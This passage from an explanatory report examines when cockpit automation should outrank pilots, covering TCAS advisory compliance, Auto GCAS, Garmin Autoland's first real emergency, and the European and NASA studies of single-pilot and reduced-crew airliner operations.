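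Pilots keep some discretion over TCAS advisories, in addition to their final legal authority. According to OpsGroup, the ICAO rule requires a crew to follow an advisory unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. FAA guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, also let a crew disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could stay clear of it. This second exception is riskier because the lights a pilot sees may belong to a different aircraft.

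Crews often fail to follow TCAS resolution advisories (RAs). *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe's airspace to check what aircraft did after an advisory. The data covered nine million flight hours (Drozdowski and Michalski, *What's Going On Up There?*). Crews followed only 38 per cent of the advisories, and in 58 per cent they did not respond adequately or went the wrong way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, gives the share of opposite manoeuvres as 34 per cent.

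Compliance was better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend did not improve in this way. FlightGlobal reported that it never exceeded 30 per cent, that about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and that up to 22 per cent went the opposite way.

If the two crews in an encounter behaved independently, and each had a 38 per cent chance of responding correctly, both would do so only about 14 per cent of the time (0.38²). That figure overstates the danger, because a weak response still helps. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500 gains nearly 500 feet in the same 35 seconds. Many of the aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway. Radar also can't show whether a crew had the other aircraft in sight, and the researchers did not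 study the reasons for non-compliance, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. The opposite manoeuvres are harder to excuse, since they can cancel the other crew's correct response.

The same summary reports that about 50 aircraft a day were flying with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, so their crews would have received no instruction to climb or descend.

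Training and automation are both remedies. Airbus has a function that helps crews fly the advisory through the autopilot or the steering cues on the display. This should help most with slow or weak responses, because the pilot no longer has to disconnect the autopilot and judge the manoeuvre by hand. A crew determined to follow the controller could still override it.

### Auto GCAS

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, makes the aircraft climb away from terrain, whereas terrain warnings on airliners leave the climb to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, this followed nearly three decades of research by the company, the Air Force and NASA.

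The Auto GCAS computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, using the aircraft's measured position. The computer prompts the pilot near the last moment when the escape would still work. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control, flies the escape and hands the aircraft back, as Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

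The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

where *v* is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, *n* is the load factor and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 490 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull costs about 1,500 feet. Each second of delay costs another 580 feet or so, which is why a pilot who is still working out what is wrong at that height can't be relied on to recover.

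The engineers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that often interrupted them would spoil missions, and pilots would turn it off. It could also cause a crash by taking over at a bad moment.

Waiting until the last moment reduces false alarms. At 10,000 feet, a steep dive is little evidence that the pilot needs help. Close to the last possible recovery, a pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up already, so a dive that continues that far suggests the pilot does need help. However, waiting leaves less margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

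According to Defence Blog, a conscious pilot can override an Auto GCAS manoeuvre. The system therefore outranks the pilot only if the pilot does not intervene. It needs no input from the pilot, so it can save someone who is unconscious and could not respond to a cockpit warning. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that on 5 May 2016 the system rolled an F-16 upright and saved a pilot from an allied country who had passed out during a training manoeuvre.

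*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, which seems to be the latest official count. It also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 fatalities.

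The saves are impressive because each probably prevented a crash. But the break-even condition also applies when a machine overrides a person, and there seems to be no public figure for how many safe flights the system spoiled. No confirmed crash caused by Auto GCAS turned up in the research for this report, which is encouraging but weaker evidence of safety than a published failure rate would be.

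Auto GCAS cannot recover an aircraft that is too badly damaged or too slow to fly the predicted escape. If its position data is wrong, it could compare that escape with the wrong terrain. In 2001 an F-16 without the system flew into the ground, killing the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. A squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command thought the system could have saved them.

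### Autoland's first emergency

The American avionics maker Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019 for small aircraft, which often have only one pilot. Anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button. The Air Current explains that it can also start by itself, for example after sustained use of Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode, which brings the aircraft down when cabin pressure gets too low.

Once active, Autoland picks a nearby airport based on factors such as distance, runway length, weather and terrain. It works out a route and broadcasts its plans to controllers and other pilots, then flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who has recovered can take over by disconnecting the autopilot.

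Loss of cabin pressure is a good reason for an automatic trigger. At 23,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen may be able to act sensibly for only a few minutes, and lack of oxygen impairs judgement before the person notices anything wrong. A pilot in that condition can't be trusted to decide whether help is needed. Billings had proposed that pilots and automation should monitor each other, and automation should monitor the pilot for this kind of impairment.

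Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Built in 1984, it had received Autoland only that February, according to King Air Magazine. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the aircraft suddenly lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes a company statement that the emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

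Early reports suggested that the pilots had been incapacitated, as the system's automated messages had indicated, but the operator denies this. Autoland activated automatically, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the pilots deliberately let it keep control as a "conservative judgment".

If the operator is right, the messages about incapacitation were false. Autoland had detected low cabin pressure and a continuing emergency descent, neither of which shows that a pilot is unconscious. The mistake did no apparent harm, since controllers would have cleared the way in either case, but it is a small example of automation sending out information that the people aboard knew was false.

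Garmin and the FAA have confirmed only part of the operator's account. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that an emergency Autoland system "was activated". The quoted statement does not mention anyone's physical condition. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reported on 28 December that the US authorities were reviewing the event. Without a published investigation report, the claim that the pilots were fit and chose to leave the system on rests on their employer's word.

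The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test flight, in real weather and traffic, but not how often it will. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95 per cent, so evidence of its reliability has to come from certification testing. The flight was also an easier test than the one Autoland was built for, because two pilots were watching and could have taken over.

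### When a machine should have priority

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 35 seconds | A few seconds | Minutes |
| Goal | Pass another aircraft at a safe height | Miss the ground | Choose a runway and land |
| Main data | Distances and both aircraft's altitudes | Position, altitude and a terrain map | Position, plus airport and weather data |
| A pilot who disagrees | Can fly something else | Can cancel the manoeuvre | Can disconnect the autopilot |

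The case for letting automation act is stronger when a pilot would be killed before understanding the problem. But the same lack of time prevents a pilot from correcting automation that is wrong, as on Qantas 72. There can also be good reason to let automation act when time is available. The King Air pilots had minutes, but it made sense to let Autoland start because they might have been unable to use that time.

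Designers can specify the right action in advance when a system has a narrow goal. TCAS has to separate aircraft vertically, and Auto GCAS has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Even these goals can conflict with others, since an instruction to descend would be disastrous just above a hill. The designers therefore added limits. According to the Tupolev's manual, its TCAS gave no resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent, and terrain warnings took priority.

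Autoland's goal is much broader, which weakens the case for letting it outrank a fit pilot. The Qantas crew chose Learmonth partly because passengers were badly hurt. Autoland can compare runways, but it can't detect that a passenger needs a particular hospital. If an aircraft has no capable pilot, Autoland's choice of airport is still far better than none, even if it is imperfect.

Reliable measurements seem to be the most important condition, because without them a system's other advantages work against the crew. MCAS had a narrow goal and acted faster than many pilots could diagnose it, but it relied on a single angle-of-attack vane. Spoofing could cause similar harm if a system acted automatically on a false position. Today's false terrain warnings still leave the decision to the pilot. TCAS also has a gap in its measurements because it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off,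 so a crew who hear no advisory still need to look outside.

The need for coordination between aircraft is a separate argument that applies only to TCAS. A pilot who cancels Auto GCAS mainly risks his own aircraft, whereas the Tupolev crew's decision also made the Boeing crew's correct response fatal. Compliance data suggest that a rule alone doesn't solve this, because many crews still manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

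The BFU's 2004 recommendation to ICAO sensibly limits pilots' discretion. A crew may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, but must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. By the earlier estimate, a crew who stay level still leave about 700 feet between the aircraft if the other crew follow TCAS.

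## One pilot or two: measuring what the crew adds

All the airliners in the accidents described so far had at least two pilots aboard. Some manufacturers want to build airliners that need only one at the controls for part or all of a flight. Before allowing this, a regulator has to work out what the second pilot contributes, so the dispute over these plans has led to some of the few attempts to measure it.

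Airline crews have shrunk before. ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a briefing from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, lists a crew of four for the de Havilland Comet of 1952: two pilots, a flight engineer and a radio operator who also navigated. The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has two. Machines could take over the engineer's and navigator's tasks, but the second pilot is harder to replace because part of the job is to check the first.

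### The two proposals

*Extended minimum-crew operations* would leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be on duty for takeoff and landing. Very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can rest in turn, and the proposal is meant to reduce the number of pilots on board. *Single-pilot operations* would have only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight, as is already done on some small business jets.

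The cruise proposal would extend a practice that European guidance already allows. One pilot can nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

### What the European study found

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They listed the situations a two-pilot crew has to handle, from a routine call to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that the cruise proposal would be as safe as flying with two pilots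 on duty.

| Problem | With both pilots on duty | With one asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying becomes ill | In a 1971 simulation, colleagues noticed subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average | No instrument detects every form of it |
| An emergency needs both pilots | Both are awake | The woken pilot may think poorly for up to 35 minutes |
| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both put on masks | The sleeper may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put one on |
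| A pilot needs the toilet | The other takes over | The pilot flying has to wait or wake the other |
| A pilot makes a mistake | The other may catch it | The pilot has to catch it alone |

The last row is the most relevant to absurd outputs. Zon and Roelen write that the hardest failures to detect are those that give wrong but plausible data without a warning, such as GPS spoofing. They expect software to cross-check some predictable tasks, but found no solution that replaces the second pilot's checks in general.

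The study could not judge the systems under development because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. It concluded only that the case for the proposal has not been made, which is weaker than finding the proposal dangerous. A safety regulator is still right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that if the only pilot aboard may collapse at any moment, the aircraft must be able to finish the flight by itself, including a takeoff already under way. The pilot would then mostly watch the aircraft fly itself and step in when something unforeseen happens. Bainbridge (1983) described this as a job that people do badly.

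The alternatives have problems too. A trained member of the cabin crew could act as a backup, but would need regular practice and would not be aboard most cargo flights. A pilot on the ground could help, but only with a secure and reliable radio link. If that pilot supervised several flights, a sudden emergency would come after a long period of inactivity. An airline that assigned a ground pilot to every flight would still be paying a second pilot.

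### Nine crews over the Atlantic

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger simulator experiment, held in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator. In both, the captain was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. In one scenario a passenger became seriously ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession.

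Most pilots found the medical case manageable, and the median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10 while they were alone. The hydraulic failures were harder, even though the autopilot kept working. Three of the nine pilots rated the mental demand above 8, and two of those rated it 10.

One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, then re-engaged it when a warning alerted him. Another pilot, with a sick passenger aboard, decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. Zon and Roelen cite this as an example of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are.

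According to Niedermeier and Buch, however, the pilot found the mistake himself while explaining his plan to the returning captain. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon and missed the notice of its closure. So two pilots made much the same mistake in different roles. The remedies Niedermeier and Buch list include explaining the problem aloud, if necessary to a rubber duck on top of the instrument panel. That would have helped the first pilot about as much as talking to the captain did, though the captain could also have supplied a fact he had missed.

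Two pilots together could also make an odd decision. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked. The result ruled out all the nearby airports, so they flew on to London, about an hour further, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether this was caution or an oversight.

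The experiment also tested the rule that a woken pilot should wait 15 minutes before doing anything. The captains had not really slept, and they ignored the rule in five of the nine medical scenarios and six of the nine hydraulic ones. This seems realistic, since a captain who wakes to a double hydraulic failure is unlikely to wait because a checklist says so, however badly he may be thinking.

In the second experiment, some pilots did sleep. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) had five crews fly an A320 simulator early in the morning. Three crews had to wake the resting pilot unexpectedly, and an engine fire followed within minutes. They dealt with the fire as quickly as the crews whose resting pilot had woken on schedule. But in one of the three, the woken pilot did not consider himself fit to act, and the other pilot did the work alone.

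Neither experiment could measure accident rates. Suppose, for illustration, that two pilots mishandle an emergency 1 time in 100 and a lone pilot 2 times in 100. The chance that nine lone pilots would all succeed is 0.98⁹, or 83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for nine two-pilot crews. An experiment of this size would therefore usually record no failures among lone pilots, even if flying alone doubled the risk. Niedermeier and Buch say their experiment was meant to identify hazards, not to count them.

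### NASA's comparison

The most direct comparison of crew sizes is a joint NASA and FAA study that Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA reported in 2017. They tested 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator under three arrangements: two pilots, two pilots with one resting away from the controls, and one pilot alone. The tests used six failures, including a hydraulic leak, a loss of reliable airspeed and a fault in the shaft that drives a generator. Different pilots faced the same failure under each arrangement, so the researchers could compare crew sizes without anyone having practised the failure.

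Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than full crews, and rated their own performance and the safety of the flight significantly worse. However, the pilots overcame the failures in every arrangement.

Both sides can cite this study. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in North America, says the study concluded that single-pilot operations pose an unacceptable risk in an emergency. Werfelman (2018), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes the researchers as saying that the data support the importance of human pilots in recovering from failures, "even in SPO" (single-pilot operations). Supporters of smaller crews could add that none of the pilots crashed.

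ALPA's summary is too strong if it suggests that the experiment measured accident risk. The ratings are subjective, and pilots may be reluctant to say that one person can do a two-person job. But the absence of crashes is not reassuring either, for the same reason as in Munich. The increase in workload is the most solid result, and it matters because a busy pilot has less attention to spare for a number that looks wrong. The 737 is an older design, so it was a harder test than the aircraft that manufacturers have in mind would be.

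### Who wants the change, and why

According to ATI, the original motive for single-pilot airliners was money, and a possible shortage of pilots later became a major reason. In *Single-pilot airline operations*, Harris (2023) writes that most major manufacturers of aircraft and cockpit equipment are working on single-pilot designs. Manufacturers could sell such an aircraft as cheaper to run. Airbus's aims include detecting a drowsy pilot, simplifying the cockpit and making the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events, all of which would also be worth having with two pilots.

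Airlines would save on pilots' pay with smaller crews, but few have campaigned openly for them. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on reduced crews for long flights. The airline confirmed its involvement but had not decided whether to use the system.

The savings are less certain than they seem. Zon and Roelen found no clear economic benefit from the cruise proposal, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are. Unless sleeping through part of the cruise entitles a pilot to a longer working day, an airline would presumably still need a third pilot on the longest routes. The business case therefore depends on relaxing those limits. Pilots in the Munich experiment worried that a flight might come to depend on the planned rest, so that waking the captain would also mean ending the trip.

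Unions have an interest in pilots' jobs. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots' associations called their concerns "real, substantiated, and now supported by science", which goes a little further than the European study did. They also accused supporters of the single-pilot concept of putting commercial convenience before safety. This interest does not make their safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at the data behind it, as with a manufacturer's claims.

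EASA has put the proposals aside for now. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency thinks the concept needs more research and new technology. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* adds that the agency is writing special requirements for advanced cockpit equipment, which it intends to introduce on aircraft that still carry two pilots. This seems the right order, because airlines could then find out how often the equipment catches a mistake while a second pilot is there to catch the ones it misses.

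### Rescues that leave no record

Etherington, Last and colleagues, who worked on the NASA comparison, note that accident statistics cite the crew as a causal factor in more than 60 per cent of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. But counting only accidents understates what pilots contribute to safety, because an accident always leads to an investigation, while a pilot who notices a wrong altitude and corrects it usually has nothing to report.

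One way to find the problems that crews put right is to watch ordinary flights. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit and notes the problems the crew meet and the mistakes they make. A joint FAA and industry working group used these audits in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, its 2013 report on flight-deck automation. It found that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights.

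In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compared how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error causes accidents. Airliners made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error caused 80 per cent of the accidents, it caused about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights, they did so on 48.8 million. On these assumptions, pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident due to human error.

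This ratio is easy to misread, because managing a malfunction is not the same as preventing an accident. Most malfunctions are minor, and some would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. But the figure can be put to better use. Let *x* be the share of these malfunctions that would have ended in an accident if nobody had acted. Crews prevented more accidents than human error caused if

48.8 million × *x* > 310

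so *x* has to be above about 1 in 157,000. If one malfunction in 10,000 would have been disastrous, crews prevented 4,880 accidents. If the share was one in a million, they prevented 49. Nobody has measured *x*, but today's airliners hand many failures to the pilot because their designers expected one to be there, so it would be surprising if the true share were below the threshold. The 310 accidents also include mistakes by people other than pilots and flights that crews failed to save, so the real threshold is lower.

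The estimate compares today's crews with an empty cockpit in today's aircraft, which nobody is proposing. An airliner designed to fly without a crew would handle many of those malfunctions itself. Holbrook and colleagues recommended learning from what people do on successful flights, and engineers would need the same knowledge to design such an aircraft.

### What the second pilot adds to the break-even condition

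The break-even condition compares the accidents that crews prevent with those they cause by overriding automation that was right. A second pilot can affect both. Let *d*₁ and *f*₁ be the rates for one pilot, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ those for two. With *p* again as the share of flights with a dangerous automation failure, the number of accidents a second pilot prevents per flight is

*p*(*d*₂ − *d*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

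The first part of what a second pilot adds is extra rescues when the automation fails. The second is the false overrides that one pilot stops the other from making. This second part could be larger, since automation works correctly on nearly every flight, but it could also be negative if the two pilots confuse each other, as the Air France copilots did. Pilot illness has to be counted separately, because it can happen whether or not the automation is working.

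| Term | Evidence | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Investigations and manufacturers' records | Roughly, for known faults, but not for undiscovered ones |
| *d*₂ | Groups of similar events, such as the 14 of 15 crews who kept control after losing their airspeed on an A330 or A340 | For a few faults, but not overall |
| *d*₁ | Simulator experiments | Not yet, because the samples are too small |
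| *f*₂ | Accident reports | Only an upper limit |
| *f*₁ | Accidents in small aircraft with one pilot | Not for airliners, because the aircraft, training and flights differ |

The same NASA figures give an upper limit on *f*₂. Even if all 310 accidents had been false overrides, the rate would be 310 in 244 million flights, or about 1.3 per million. The true rate must be well below that, because the 310 accidents include bad landings, navigation errors and much else.

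The unknown terms are therefore the ones that concern a single pilot, and the dispute is about those. Airlines could estimate these terms better by recording how often one pilot corrects the other on ordinary flights. Such a record still would not capture the errors that a lone pilot avoids by being more careful, or makes because nobody is watching.

### Incapacitation

Illness provides the clearest evidence for a second pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite 1993 figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration. During the 1980s, scheduled American airline flights had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot aircraft.

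With 51 successes out of 51, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, but this is much better evidence than exists for most kinds of rescue. The comparison with charter flights is less fair than it looks, because those figures come from accident data, and a lone pilot who felt faint and recovered in time might never have appeared in them.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also give a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, which looks about ten times too low. At that rate, 51 cases would have taken more than 1.1 billion flight hours, far more than American airlines flew in the 1980s.

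Doctors who certify pilots use a rule of thumb that shows how much rests on the colleague. It accepts a 1 per cent chance that a pilot will become incapacitated during a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is roughly one in a million per hour. About a tenth of a short flight is critical, meaning close to the ground, and the rule assumes that the second pilot fails to take over in one of every 100 such cases. The resulting risk of an accident is

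1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Without a second pilot or an automatic landing system, both reductions disappear, because the aircraft will crash no matter when in the flight the pilot falls ill. The risk is then one in a million per hour, a thousand times higher. A reliable system like Autoland could remove most of the added risk, but only if it detected the illness, and near the ground it would have to do so almost immediately.

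Partial incapacitation is far more common and harder to detect. In a survey for the European project, airline crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired.

### Fatigue

In 2023 the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, drew attention to a survey of fatigue among pilots in Europe. According to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023), 75 per cent of the pilots surveyed had had at least one microsleep (a lapse into sleep lasting seconds) while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Only 12 per cent trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

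These numbers are self-reported, and the ECA campaigns for stricter limits on working hours. Tired pilots may also have been more likely to answer. But even a much lower figure would matter. If microsleeps occurred at random and all pilots were equally prone to them, 75 per cent would correspond to an average of about 1.4 microsleeps per pilot in four weeks. Few of them can have had serious consequences, since the autopilot keeps flying and a colleague is usually awake.

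Fatigue makes people a less reliable safeguard, but it does not clearly favour one pilot over two. Four of the five crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly dozed off. But the resting pilots who were left undisturbed slept for an average of 99 minutes, and they might be more alert for the landing than two pilots who had both struggled to stay awake all night. Zon and Roelen could not say whether fatigue would go up or down overall.

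### Germanwings 9525

A pilot can also crash an aircraft deliberately. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door and changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the autopilot began a steady descent. The captain tried to break the door down, but about ten minutes after the descent began the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA found that the copilot had hidden a mental illness from his employer.

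The automation worked correctly throughout. An altitude of 100 feet was a valid entry, just as the beacon in Bogotá was a valid entry in the Cali accident, and the system did not check whether it made sense over the Alps. A system like Auto GCAS might have prevented the crash, but only if a conscious pilot could not cancel it. Pilots would then also be unable to cancel it when it was acting on a false position.

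A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his copilot and flew into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. In both cases the second pilot would probably have stopped the descent if he had been in the cockpit. With reduced crews, one pilot would be alone for longer and more predictable periods, and on single-pilot flights the pilot would be alone the whole time. After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, but it later let airlines decide after assessing the risk.

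Deliberate crashes are too rare to give a precise rate. Neither of these crashes belongs in *f*, since the pilots were not trying to correct the automation, but any total of what people contribute has to subtract the 183 deaths.

### Could a learned system give the second opinion?

EASA expects some cockpit assistants to use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's rules. Its 2024 guidance divides such systems into three levels by how much they do. At Level 1 they assist a person. At Level 2 they work with a person as a team, and at the upper end they can take some decisions themselves. At Level 3 they act largely on their own, with a person supervising at most. The guidance covers only the first two levels, and only systems that stop learning before they enter service.

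For human oversight, the guidance calls for explanations that users can understand in time to act on them. The system must also monitor whether it is operating in the conditions it was designed for and alert the user when it is not. These requirements are sensible, but an explanation takes time to read. The Qantas 72 pilots had no time to read one, and at Amsterdam three pilots failed to act on a single displayed word.

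AVweb's September 2026 article *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has published its first proposed regulations on AI. The agency is now working out how to apply them to particular parts of aviation and to Level 3 systems.

The advantage of a learned system as a second opinion is that it could catch absurd readings that nobody had thought to describe in advance, which ordinary software can't do. For example, a system trained on millions of normal flights could flag a radio height of minus 8 feet at a barometric altitude of 2,000 feet, because the two never occur together. But it would flag readings for being unusual, and real emergencies are unusual too. It would also need independent data, because a checker that takes its position from the same spoofed GPS receiver as the system it checks would probably miss the error.

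False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous false output occurs on 1 flight in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm on 1 normal flight in 1,000. In ten million flights, it would give 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A pilot who heard an alarm would be right to doubt it, and would have to decide whether to act on it without a second pilot's help.

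Conventional software could have caught the mistakes that pilots made in Munich. It could have compared the chosen airport with the list of closures, or flagged that the crew had left out reverse thrust. Pilots in the experiment asked for a system that would suggest suitable airports, partly to get an idea other than their own. Conventional software may be able to do much of the cross-checking on an ordinary flight, in which case the second pilot's advantage would lie in situations that nobody had anticipated.

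Developers could in principle test a learned system on such situations by leaving whole types of failure out of its training, then replaying flights such as Qantas 72 and Turkish 1951 to see whether it gave a warning in time. They would also have to count its warnings on normal flights. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project called EvoFLIGHT that aims to develop AI assistants for problems such as missing cross-checks and pilot incapacitation, but the description gives no results. No published trial seems to have shown a learned system catching unforeseen errors on airline flights as well as a second pilot does.
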